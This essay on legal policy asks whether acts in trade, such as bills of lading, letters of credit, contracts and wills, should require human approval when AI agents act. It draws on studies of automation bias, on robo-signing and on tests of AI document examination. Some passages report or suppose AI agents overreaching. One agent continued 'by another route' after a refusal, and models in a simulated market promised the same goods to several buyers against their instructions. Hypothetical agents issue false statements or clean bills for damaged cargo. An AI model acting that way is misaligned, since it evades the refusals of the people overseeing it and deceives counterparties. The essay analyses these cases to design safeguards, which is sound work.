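Many users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving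 rather than growing trust.

Experienced users may supervise differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which they let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This works for software that someone can still repair, but less well for a letter of credit, which binds the bank as soon as its agent issues it.

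Setting rules in advance does not necessarily prevent overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared case-by-case approval with having users first write rules for what the agent could do. The rule-writers blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. But 114 of their 140 rules only told the agent to ask again later, and users themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. A flat ban on the category covering private data would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking any necessary action. A standing mandate with firm limits could work the same way where the limits are as easy to draw.

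### Trusting the machine over the instruments

Psychologists studied over-reliance on automation long before AI agents existed. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Students given a computerised aid that was usually right did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to mention, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

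The participants were students in a simulator, not experienced document examiners, but an examiner whose screen shows "no discrepancies" is in a similar position because the bill of lading is there to read and the software has already given an answer. In a 2000 study by the same researchers, participants made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This gives some support for naming the person who approves an act, provided that being named has consequences for them.

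### Affidavits signed unread

"Robo-signing", the practice of signing legal documents in bulk without checking them, came to light in 2010 when employees of American mortgage companies described it under oath. Marketplace's *'Robo-signing' comes under scrutiny* (2010) reported in September that Ally Financial had stopped foreclosures and evictions in 23 states after finding that employees had approved documents without reading them. Many of the documents were affidavits in which the signer swore to personal knowledge of the debt.

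The most detailed account is *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The bank's incomplete records show 809,000 documents signed over two years. The ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000. Many signers checked only that the document named them. One manager testified that a vice president had told her the information was already verified and she just needed to find the "Sign Here" sticker. Quality control staff checked that the name stamps were straight and legible.

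The bank also judged employees partly by volume. It expected as many as 50 documents an hour, or 72 seconds each, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*. One manager signed about 8,800 documents a month in the summer of 2010.

The law here required a sworn statement from someone who knew the facts and a notary who watched them sign, but at Bank of America the notaries routinely did not watch. A rule requiring humans to sign bills of lading could fail in the same way if a carrier gave one clerk thousands to sign.

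The scandal does not show how many mistakes a proper review would have caught. The auditors checked the arithmetic in only seven affidavits and found inconsistent interest calculations. Bank of America said its own review had found no problems, although it resubmitted 102,000 affidavits.

Affidavits report facts to a court, whereas most acts in the coffee sale create or transfer rights. Mortgage assignments are closer to those acts because they establish who holds the rights in a property loan, somewhat as an endorsement does for a cargo. Reuters found in 2011 that at least six people already known as robo-signers had each signed thousands of assignments in the preceding months.

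### Three approvals for one payment

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it sent nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan.

Three people had approved the payment. According to the trial court's findings, the bank's software would pay out the principal unless the operator redirected it to an internal account in three fields. The first employee filled in only one, the second checked the entry, and the third approved it. All three believed that one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not show the amount. The warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

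Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. The trial court let them keep it in 2021. Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) explains that the appeals court disagreed because the debt was not yet due and the payment was unusual enough to put the lenders on notice of a mistake. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

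This is a single incident, and nobody publishes a count of the wrong payments that such procedures stop. But it applies more directly to trade than the other human failures do, because paying is itself a constitutive act. Unlike robo-signers, the three employees looked at the transaction, but they all misunderstood it in the same way. A fourth person who shared their belief and saw the same screen would probably have approved it too. A line reading "total leaving the bank: $900 million" would have given them a much better chance of catching the mistake.

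### How often trade documents fail

The usual measure of human performance under letters of credit is the share of presentations that contain discrepancies when first submitted. The main figures come from USCIB, an American business association; ICC's *Reducing discrepancy rates under Documentary Credits* (2022); and an article Roberto Bergami, an Australian academic, wrote for ICC after 2010.

| Share discrepant or refused at first | Date | Source | Basis |
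|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | Between 1993 and 2007 | USCIB | Estimate |
| 70% | Long-standing figure by 2010 | ICC, as Bergami reports | Estimate |
| 30–35% | 2010 or later | Unnamed sceptics, as Bergami reports | Belief |
| 25% or less in nearly three quarters of cases | 2010 or later | Bergami's Australian study | More than 150 responses from manufacturers exporting to Southeast Asia |
| 65–80% | June 2022 | ICC | Estimate |

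The high figures have no published method, and ICC admitted in 2010 that the industry lacked comprehensive statistics. The Australian study has a clearer basis but covers only one group of exporters. The evidence supports the claim that discrepancies are common, but not that two thirds of presentations fail.

These are also mostly failures in preparing documents. In the Australian study, documents that the exporter produces alone, such as the invoice and packing list, accounted for 27.7% of discrepancies. Software that copies the same data into every document should prevent many of the typing errors that one exporter called unavoidable. The figures therefore support letting AI agents draft documents more than letting them decide on payment.

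Some refusals are the bank's mistake. ICC lists invalid refusals as a separate category and blames them on unclear credits and examiners who do not know the rules well enough. It adds that a single examiner often makes the decision. In 2018 a Thai exporter told ICC that its own checkers had needed at least five years' experience to spot enough errors. None of these sources measures how many discrepancies human examiners miss, which is needed to judge whether AI would do better.

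### AI as a document examiner

The most informative test of AI on trade documents is *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, November 2026). It used 345 real cases from one institution. Each case contained the letter of credit's requirements for the bill of lading and the invoice, and the details from those two documents. Experienced annotators had found 86 discrepancies across 64 cases.

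The researchers' own system works in two stages. A language model turns each requirement into a precise check, for example that the bill must say "freight prepaid". A conventional program then compares the check with the document. They compared this with other ways of using the same model, and with checks written by humans:

| Method | Compliant cases wrongly rejected (of 281) | Discrepant cases wrongly accepted (of 64) | Discrepancies found (of 86) |
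|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Model judges the documents directly | 43 | 58 | Not reported |
| AI agent looks up details and judges them | 243 | 11 | 28 |
| Specially trained model writes checks, program applies them | 132 | 16 | 39 |
| Humans write checks, program applies them | 56 | 17 | 49 |

Accepting everything gives the right answer in 81% of cases, more than any other method. An employee who always clicks "approve" would score just as well, so a bank needs to count the discrepancies its approvers catch to know whether they are paying attention.

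Most of the errors in the last row come from comparing text too crudely. The program rejected documents that added harmless details or wrote the same information differently. It also accepted wording that contained the required phrase but changed its meaning. A competent examiner who looked at these items would probably catch both kinds of error.

The difficulty is getting the examiner to look at the wrongly accepted cases. If the bank sends every rejection to a specialist, the specialist can correct the 132 false ones, but the 16 wrongly accepted cases would go straight to payment. In six of those, the model had never turned the failed requirement into a check, so the system's log would not show the omission. A human would have to read the credit itself to notice it.

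A bank that rightly refused payment would still have to pay if its single notice listed only false objections. The trained system rightly refused 48 cases, but in at least nine it had found none of the real discrepancies and relied only on other objections, such as false ones.

Choi and colleagues used a small model that a bank can run on its own computers, because the documents are confidential. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of them. The study also did not cover other required documents or the reading of scanned pages. It treated the annotators' judgement as correct and left for future work the question of whether examiners save time by checking the system's output.

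Other tests are weaker evidence of current performance. *Artificial Intelligence Role in Automation of Trade Document Examination* (Khalil and Kerbache, 2022) reported that AI made fewer errors and worked faster than human checkers, but its abstract gives no figures. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models became much worse at detecting errors in financial documents as the documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,000 words, but its best model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In a survey by ICC (2025), 90% of respondents said they were investing in AI, so banks probably have unpublished internal results.

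### AI agents that buy and sell

Trials of AI agents in markets show which mistakes a human approver might catch. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval. One agent had not learned in a ten-minute interview that its user already owned a snowboard, and it bought him an identical one. He would surely have stopped the purchase if he had been asked to approve it.

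Bad prices were harder to notice. In parallel runs, some participants had a weaker model without knowing it. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. If the exporter's agent sells coffee at $390 when a better one would have got $400, a manager who approves the contract will probably think the price is fine.

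Promising the same goods twice is a more serious error. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market and tested five models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5. The instructions told the agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. All five models still tried to promise a single item to several buyers, 71 times in total. The total rose to 107 when the researchers added sales targets and deadlines. The number of deals also rose, but by about 32%, compared with about 51% for attempted double promises.

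These were simulated sales of phones and tablets on a platform that did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. A coffee exporter's stock system might reserve the coffee. Without such a system, the exporter's agent could sell the same 400 bags to two buyers, and a manager who approved the contracts separately would see two sensible sales. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A simple program that subtracts each sale from the stock is a better safeguard against double selling than a person who sees one contract at a time.

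### Conditions that improve review

The experiment with paid testers suggests that people review better when they have fewer requests. A carrier could ask its manager to review only bills that differ from the loading record or exceed a set value. But, as the document test shows, this depends on the software recognising which bills are unusual. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining bills would give the manager some chance of finding what the software missed.

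Reviewers also need information from beyond the agent's summary, such as the loading record for the wet coffee. More material is not always better, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends drawing attention to important actions and unexpected behaviour. The order in which people see information can also matter. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think before accepting an AI recommendation, for instance by deciding for themselves first, reduced over-reliance. Participants liked those designs least, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction may end up with one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

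How much time a person has to review a transaction depends partly on scheduling. A bank has five banking days to refuse documents, but an officer who receives the file an hour before the deadline has only an hour. The evidence on robo-signing suggests that production targets can leave no time for review.

The power to refuse is plainly necessary, though none of these studies isolates its effect. A refusal must also cover the result the person objects to. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If a manager refuses to sell 400 bags at $360, the agent should not come back with two contracts for 200 bags each at the same price.

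## The arguments for and against reserving an act for humans

People catch few errors in routine approvals, so a legislator needs a good reason to require human approval. The best reason is that the act must reflect a particular person's own decision, as a will must. That reason doesn't apply to a routine order under a contract that people have already negotiated. A bill of lading is an intermediate case, where there are good grounds for making someone examine the cargo and for limiting what an AI agent may issue, but not for requiring a human signature.

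Nobody appears to have proposed barring AI from executing bills of lading, letters of credit or other trade documents. Most of the arguments come from related debates about legal formalities, liability and automation.

### Bars that legislators have proposed

Several American states have passed or are considering laws that deny AI systems legal personhood (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood*). Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would also bar an AI system from owning property, marrying, or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any attempt to give it a spouse or a leadership post would be void (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill's sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Route Fifty, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal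 banning AI personhood*). A Missouri bill is similar (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1769*).

These bills restrict an AI system's legal status more than its actions. An Ohio exporter could still use an AI agent as a tool to conclude sales, although an agent that ran the whole business might count as a manager. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* predicts that the bills will have little immediate effect, because AI systems have no legal rights or duties to lose. By contrast, the Delaware proposal would let an AI agent manage a company's daily affairs within a regulatory sandbox, PYMNTS reports.

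The European Union has reserved one constitutive act for humans. Its 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform, such as a delivery app. That worker can lose their livelihood as a result, which is rarely a risk when one company rejects another's shipment of coffee.

Reformers of trade document law have focused on the document and the system that holds it. The Law Commission's *Electronic trade documents* sets out "gateway criteria" for the document, but not for whoever issues or transfers it.

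### What form is for

In "Consideration and Form" (1941), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked why the law sometimes insists on writing, seals or signatures. He distinguished three functions:

- The evidentiary function is to prove that a contract exists and what it says.
- The cautionary function is to make people think before they bind themselves.
- The channelling function is to give people a recognised way to show that they mean to be legally bound, and courts a simple way to tell. Fuller borrowed a comparison with the stamp on a coin, which saves everyone from testing the metal.

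The evidentiary function survives when software signs, as long as somebody keeps the records. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* warns that when AI agents make millions of transactions a day, the record may be incomplete, missing or different on each side. The association is promoting a technical standard to fix this, but the problem is real. A duty to keep complete logs would address it better than approval by an employee who doesn't remember the transaction. Fuller thought that a written document, a witness or a notary could each supply the evidence.

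Channelling also still works when an AI agent performs the act, and may even work better, because it is clear on a platform whether the carrier has issued the bill of lading. The risk is that an AI agent puts the company's name under everything it writes, including casual emails, which makes the name less informative as a signal.

The cautionary function mostly disappears when an AI agent completes the transaction. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* points out that payments law traditionally assumes a human decision at the time of payment, and that AI shopping agents complete purchases without one. Even a narrow standing mandate preserves only part of the cautionary function.

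Caution mainly protects the person who performs the act from their own haste. Commercial law rarely gives companies this protection, and an English exporter can sell $160,000 of coffee over the telephone. A company that wants its staff to hesitate can arrange that itself. The argument from caution is much stronger where the law already uses formal requirements to protect individuals, such as when someone guarantees another person's debt. If software could sign such guarantees under a vague instruction given months earlier, the guarantees would meet the formal requirements without protecting the guarantor from haste.

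### Strangers who rely on the act

The bank that takes the bill of lading cannot ask how the carrier's AI agent works or insist on human approval. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) presents agency law's rules for outsiders as a response to the harm agents can cause others. Someone who favours reservation could argue that outsiders need at least as much protection from software, and that a human signatory would provide it.

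But the bank could never inspect the carrier's clerk either. It relied on the carrier being liable for what the clerk signed, and the carrier is equally liable for what its software signs. Human involvement protects the bank only when that liability is worth little, because the carrier is insolvent or the law gives the bank no claim.

The argument is more useful for deciding who should make the rules. Third parties to a contract cannot bargain for safeguards, so any they need must come from a legislature, a platform's rulebook or an insurer.

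### Acts that nobody can undo

If a bank sends an irrevocable letter of credit with a mistake in it, the exporter can hold the bank to the mistake. Such an act should therefore be checked more carefully beforehand. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) expresses this idea mathematically. An AI agent may act alone only if the estimated probability that an act falls within its authority reaches a threshold that never falls as the act becomes more serious. The threshold might be 95% for sending a routine enquiry and 99.9% for opening a credit.

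Such a threshold determines when the agent should ask a person. Whether asking is worth the trouble also depends on how good the person is at spotting errors. A rough estimate of what review saves is

chance of an error × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss that nobody can recover.

Suppose one credit in a thousand omits an essential document, the bank would lose the full $160,000 each time, and a reviewer catches half of these errors. Each review then saves $80 on average, which easily pays for ten minutes' work. If the reviewer catches only 14%, about the same share as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, the average saving drops to about $22. If the bank could correct the error afterwards for $500, even a reviewer who catches half would save only 25 cents per review.

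The bank could also check for errors without a person, by holding each credit for an hour while a second program compares it with the buyer's application. But delay can be risky, because a bank has only five banking days to refuse documents. The argument therefore supports human approval where errors are costly, permanent and easier for a person to spot than for software.

### Acts that vouch for a fact

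A clean bill of lading is a statement to later holders that the bags looked dry at loading. Supporters of reservation can argue that a person should have looked at the bags, and that a person should answer for the statement if it was a lie.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) gives an example of how nobody might be criminally liable for an AI system's false statements. In the UK it is a crime to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly to induce someone to enter into certain investment agreements. Suppose a company lets an AI system write to investors, the system learns that false claims are more persuasive, and nobody checks what it sends. The company may not have known about any of the false statements, and it was reckless only if it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If prosecutors can't prove either knowledge or recklessness, nobody can be convicted of that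 crime.

A carrier's AI agent could learn that exporters give more business to carriers that issue clean bills of lading, and start issuing them even for goods that are visibly damaged. The carrier would still be liable to a good-faith holder, because that liability does not depend on dishonesty. But there might be nobody to prosecute, and a claim for deceit would be difficult.

This gap may shrink as such incidents become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, because there are published cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, a company "knows or ought to know" about this kind of harm. That makes carelessness easier to prove, though recklessness still requires actual awareness.

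A human signature on the bill would help only if the signer had seen the bags or the loading record. The argument instead supports a duty to have an identified person or a tested instrument examine the goods, and to keep a record linking the result to the statement.

### Errors at machine speed

Blycha and colleagues also worry about scale, since courts work slowly and after the event while AI agents keep acting. For example, a faulty update on a Friday evening could make the carrier's agent issue a clean bill for every draft it receives. Its mandate allows bills for cargo worth up to $200,000 each. At one bill every 30 seconds, it could issue 960 bills, for cargo supposedly worth up to $192 million, in eight hours when a human clerk would not be working.

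Requiring a person to approve each bill would slow down an agent that repeats an error. A limit of $2 million a day would too, because it would stop the agent after ten bills of the maximum size without anyone having to monitor it. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own legal and technical system, favour writing down human judgement in advance and being able to revoke an agent's authority quickly. For repeated errors, these are better remedies than approving every act, because an employee who has to release 960 bills will probably stop reading them.

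### Whether anyone is left to hold responsible

The Law Commission uses the term "liability gaps" for situations in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. It imagines a household robot that injures a baby despite thorough testing. The makers would have a weak defence if they argued that nobody could have foreseen the injury, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. But if they took every reasonable precaution, the family may have no claim in negligence. Long supply chains make it even harder to establish who is liable, since one company may develop a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product.

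The Law Commission says such gaps are possible but not certain, and notes that the law also leaves some harm caused by humans uncompensated. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement concludes that English private law can generally deal with such harms without a new regime. Because an AI system cannot be liable, responsibility has to fall on people or companies. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce thinks victims have remedies in established areas such as contract, negligence and misrepresentation. 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* adds that the statement also covers deceit.

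For most acts in the coffee sale, the gap is even narrower. A seller that fails to deliver is normally liable however careful it was, and a bank has to honour its letter of credit. The gap remains for crimes and claims that depend on someone's state of mind, and for companies that cannot pay. Human approval helps with those crimes and claims if the approver learns the relevant facts. It doesn't help when a carrier is insolvent, because the clerk who gave the approval is unlikely to be able to pay $160,000 either.

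Registration would be a more direct remedy. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that any AI agent entering into a contract might have to be registered to an identified person or entity accountable for everything it does. Giving AI systems legal personality might also fill gaps, but Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Law Commission is concerned developers could use such systems as "liability shields".

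### If the user is liable anyway

Opponents of reservation can accept much of this and still ask why attribution isn't enough. A company that has to pay for its AI agent's mistakes already has a reason to supervise it, and probably knows better than a legislator where people are useful. Extra rules also have drawbacks. Clemens (2026) argues in *Agentic Commerce is Coming* that regulation designed for humans will delay savings for consumers and better supply chains for businesses.

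This argument is strong for ordinary sales between solvent companies. It is weaker when the company using the agent has almost no assets, or when money cannot repair the harm. It fails for a will, because the person who used the software is dead by the time anyone discovers the mistake.

### Innocent holders of void documents

Suppose a statute made every bill of lading void unless a human had approved it. A carrier's AI agent issues a bill without approval, and a bank pays $160,000 for it. The bill doesn't show whether a human approved it. The bank would lose its security because of a breach it could not have discovered, and the carrier might escape liability by proving that no human had approved the bill, as the statute required.

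Even good rules about form defeat some transactions they were not meant to stop. *The Formality of Contractual Obligation* (Murphy, 2019) gives the example of the American signature requirement for sales of $500 or more, which makes some well-considered agreements unenforceable. The buyer or seller in such a sale could at least have asked for a signature, whereas the bank had no comparable way to protect itself.

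The best reply is that a legislator could penalise the carrier and leave the bill valid. This answers the objection for documents that circulate, but the reservation would then not prevent a bad bill from taking effect.

### Two sets of rules for the same contract

UNCITRAL wanted its Model Law on Automated Contracting to avoid "dual regimes", in which legal requirements depend on whether humans were involved in a contract. Under such a regime, two contracts for 400 bags of coffee could have identical terms, yet only the one made by managers might be enforceable. The buyer would have to find out how the exporter had produced its acceptance, and might learn that a manager chose the price, software chose the delivery date and nobody remembers who sent the acceptance.

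UNCITRAL objects to different treatment based solely on the use of automation, but leaves room for other laws to restrict automated systems on grounds "peculiar" to them. Of the concerns above, speed is largely peculiar to software, and so is the absence of anyone who knew what the message contained. Irrevocability is not, because a letter of credit binds the bank just as firmly when a clerk sends it. Reserving letters of credit for humans only because they are irrevocable would create the kind of dual regime that UNCITRAL set out to avoid. A legislator could avoid this by requiring a second check on every credit, whether a person or software drafted it.

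### Delay, and blame for the approver

The studies of human review support another objection, that approval can add delay without adding much accuracy. This is a good reason not to require approval for everything. It gives little reason to drop approval for rare acts that a person reviews with the right information, and it is irrelevant where it matters legally who made the decision, not just whether it was correct.

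A human approver may also take the blame for a system they cannot control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of the paper's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. A reading from another tank misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. About a third of the uranium core melted, and early newspaper reports blamed human error.

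Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the controls, and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Focusing on the operators hid the designers' and managers' share of the responsibility.

A carrier could easily create a crumple zone of its own. A clerk who has to release 300 bills a day from a screen that doesn't show the loading records cannot prevent the error about the wet bags, but her name will be on the bill. A legislator can reduce this risk by placing the duty on someone with real control, such as the manager who decides what the screen shows, and by keeping the carrier liable to holders of the bill. Some approvers will still get more blame than they deserve, but leaving out the approver doesn't end unfair blame, since the company can always blame whoever configured the software.

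### Five tests and a condition

Most of the arguments for reservation survive, but often as arguments for some other safeguard. They suggest five questions to ask about any act:

| Test | What a "yes" supports |
|---|---|
| Could people outside the deal suffer a loss that they cannot recover? | A general rule, because they cannot protect themselves by contract |
| Is the act hard to reverse? | A delay or a second check, by a person if people see the likely errors better |
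| Does the act vouch for a fact? | An examination by an identified person or a tested instrument |
| Does its effect depend on what someone knew or intended? | A decision by that person, or by someone who sees the relevant facts |
| Could a lot of value be lost before anyone notices? | Limits on the size, number and total value of acts |

Even if the arguments favour human approval, the person approving must have the information, time and power to stop a bad act. Otherwise, requiring approval does little more than identify someone to blame.

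Kennedy (2000), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, a study of Fuller's article, describes legal rules as choices between conflicting considerations. Reserving an act for humans is also such a choice, so the tests cannot simply be added up into a score. The fourth test deserves particular weight where the law requires someone's own intention, since better software cannot supply it. The case for the other safeguards may weaken as AI agents make fewer mistakes.

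### A routine order under a framework contract

Suppose the exporter and the buyer agree on a framework contract for up to 100 bags a week at $400 each. Either side may cancel an order within 24 hours. The buyer's AI agent orders 50 bags, and the exporter's agent accepts.

The acceptance affects only the two companies. Either can reverse it within a day, and after that the exporter can probably still sell the coffee elsewhere if the buyer wants to be released. Accepting the order doesn't involve a statement about the condition of any particular bags. Knowledge might matter if the order contained an obvious mistake, such as 5,000 bags, but the weekly limit would catch that. The order is worth $20,000, and if a fault made the buyer's agent send it ten times, the framework would still limit that week's sales to $40,000.

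A human approver would see the same quantity and price as the software and have nothing useful to add. People made the important decisions when they negotiated the framework. The law should therefore not reserve this act for humans, and a sensible exporter will give its agent a standing mandate that matches the contract. Deals of this kind were already the main use of automated contracting when UNCITRAL prepared its Model Law.

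### A negotiable bill of lading

The bill for the 400 bags meets several of the tests more strongly. The bank and the buyer rely on it and could suffer a loss they cannot recover if the carrier is insolvent. The carrier can ask for the bill back and issue a corrected one while the exporter still holds it, but needs the bank's cooperation once the exporter has transferred it to the bank.

The carrier also attests in the bill to the coffee's apparent condition, which is the best reason to involve a person. The holder's claim against the carrier does not depend on what anyone at the carrier knew, although a claim for deceit would. Each bill represents $160,000 of coffee, and one faulty program could issue hundreds before anyone looked at them.

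A program can compare the loading record with the draft bill at least as reliably as a person, without the lapses that boredom causes. People are more useful where the record is ambiguous, for example when a surveyor has noted "slight staining" and someone must decide whether the bill needs a remark.

On balance, the tests support three requirements for bills of lading. The carrier should have an identified person or a tested instrument examine the cargo. It should limit its AI agent to a standing mandate with caps on the number and value of bills. A person should approve any bill when the loading record contains an adverse or unclear remark. These requirements do not mean a human must sign every bill, and breaching them should not void a bill in a good-faith holder's hands.

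Someone who worries mainly about fraud may still want a named person to answer for each document. The person responsible for the loading record would be a better choice than the clerk who presses the button, because that person can find out whether the statement is true.

### A will

According to the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a will expresses what someone wants to happen to their property, takes effect only when they die, and can be revoked until then. Its reversibility is unusual because the testator can undo any mistake for as long as they can make a new will, but the will becomes final at death, when nobody can ask them what they meant. A court can correct some errors, but only by reference to what the testator intended.

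A will mostly affects relatives, friends and charities, who usually had no part in making it. It may dispose of everything the testator owned, though an AI agent could hardly repeat an error hundreds of times for the same person. Making a will does not require the testator to vouch for any fact about the world. The fourth test is decisive, because a will's effect depends on intention, and a program's choice, however good, would not be the testator's. English law lets people leave their property largely as they wish, partly because each person is best able to judge what their own family and friends need.

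The condition is also easy to meet, because the testator normally needs to read only one draft and knows better than anyone whether it reflects their wishes. The objection about innocent holders has little force either, because a disappointed beneficiary has usually paid nothing for the gift, whereas the bank paid $160,000 for its bill of lading.

A will should therefore remain a personal act, even if software drafts it. Plans for electronic wills would not change this. *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law* (Patterson, 2026) explains that the Law Commission's draft Bill keeps every existing formality and also requires a reliable system.

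The Law Commission would let a court overlook formal defects in a will if a record made by the deceased shows their clear and genuine intentions, and those intentions had not changed by the time of death. A video in which a man tells his AI agent who should inherit his house might qualify. A will that the agent composed from his emails and bank statements would not qualify unless he had adopted it as his own, even if it matched his wishes.

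## How a rule reserving an act can be written and enforced

A rule that reserves an act for humans has little effect unless it specifies what happens when an AI agent performs the act anyway. The legislator can make the act void, let someone set it aside, penalise the company that used the agent, or weaken that company's position in court. For a bill of lading, penalising the company or weakening its position in court works better, because the people who rely on the bill cannot see how the carrier issued it. Contracting parties and platforms can also write such rules, though these bind fewer people than a statute.

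### What happens when someone breaks the rule

Suppose again that a statute requires a person to approve every bill of lading, and that the bank pays in good faith for one that the carrier's AI agent issued without approval.

If the statute makes the bill void, the bank loses its security. Making acts void also gives companies a reason to look for missing approvals when a deal turns out badly. Suppose the statute covered sales as well, and the market price of coffee fell from $400 to $350 a bag after the buyer's agent had agreed to pay $400. The buyer would save $20,000 by showing that none of its employees had approved the contract. A company with sloppy procedures could, in effect, walk away from contracts that had become unfavorable.

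An act that someone can set aside stays valid until they do so, so the legislator has to choose who gets that right. If the rule protects people from their own haste, as it might for personal guarantees, the guarantor should have the right even though her own software signed. If the rule protects outsiders, the company that used the software should not have it, because the company could then, as before, keep the acts that suit it and escape the rest. An exception for good-faith holders would protect the bank, but it would also make this a weak sanction for a document that the exporter may pass on within days.

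A penalty punishes the carrier but leaves the bill valid, and it works only if somebody checks for violations. If reviewing a bill costs the carrier $10 and a regulator inspects one bill in 200, a carrier that cares only about money will skip the review unless the penalty is more than $2,000 for each unreviewed bill the regulator finds. The fine goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate anyone who lost money.

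The company could instead lose a defence. For example, an exporter whose AI agent sold coffee without the required approval might lose the right to plead mistake. This penalty needs no regulator and costs the company nothing if the deal goes well, but it can be too harsh. If the agent had offered the coffee at $4 a bag instead of $400, the exporter would have to deliver $160,000 of coffee for $1,600, and a buyer who should have noticed the error would gain the difference. A milder version shifts the burden of proof to the company, which must show either that a person approved the act or that approval would have made no difference.

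| Consequence of the breach | Bank that paid in good faith | Carrier | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill is void | Loses its security | May escape liability by proving its own breach | Wills, which nobody pays for |
| Someone can set the bill aside, but not against a good-faith holder | Keeps its rights | Is at risk only while the exporter holds the bill | Guarantees and other acts between two parties |
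| The bill is valid, and the carrier pays a penalty | Keeps its rights but gets none of the money | Pays even if the bill was accurate | Frequent acts that a regulator can inspect |
| The bill is valid, and the carrier loses a defence or bears the burden of proof | Keeps its rights and wins disputes more easily | Pays only if there is a dispute | Acts of companies that can afford to pay |

### What a legislature can require

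A country can enact the Model Law on Automated Contracting and still reserve acts for humans. Article 2(2) preserves any rule of law on the design, commissioning, operation or use of automated systems. UNCITRAL calls this a "give way" clause, and it covers court-made and procedural law as well as statutes and regulations. "Commissioning" includes configuring and testing, so a legislature could also regulate how companies set up their AI agents without reserving any individual act. For example, it could require a daily limit on the value of transactions.

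The clause matters most when a statute voids a contract solely because no human approved it. Such a statute contradicts article 5, and article 2(2) resolves the conflict in the statute's favour. The result is less predictable if the statute only states that a manager "shall approve" each contract. A court would have to decide whether an unapproved contract is void, and might use article 5 to conclude that it is not. The drafter should therefore state what happens to a contract that lacks approval.

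UNCITRAL's Model Law still covers software when a human approver is added. It defines an automated system as one that can act without "necessary" human review, and UNCITRAL chose that word so that a system under human oversight would still count. Its attribution rules therefore also apply to a contract that an AI agent drafted and a manager approved.

Ohio's proposed ban on AI systems owning property would probably prevent anyone from naming an AI system as the holder of a bill of lading, but it would not stop the exporter's agent from transferring a bill that belongs to the exporter.

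### What the parties can agree

Two companies can reserve acts for humans by contract, without waiting for legislation. UNCITRAL's guide confirms that article 5 does not override a contractual requirement for human involvement. The parties can also agree on their own procedure for attribution.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that would let companies adopt the substance of the Model Law by contract, even if no country has enacted it. The working draft of 28 May is part of a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute (ELI), which has not yet approved it.

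Under the draft, the parties can decide which automated systems are eligible by listing particular systems, setting technical or functional requirements, or admitting any suitable system. None of the terms reserves an act for humans outright, but a functional requirement can have that effect. For example, the exporter and the buyer could admit only systems that hold every price change until a named manager confirms it.

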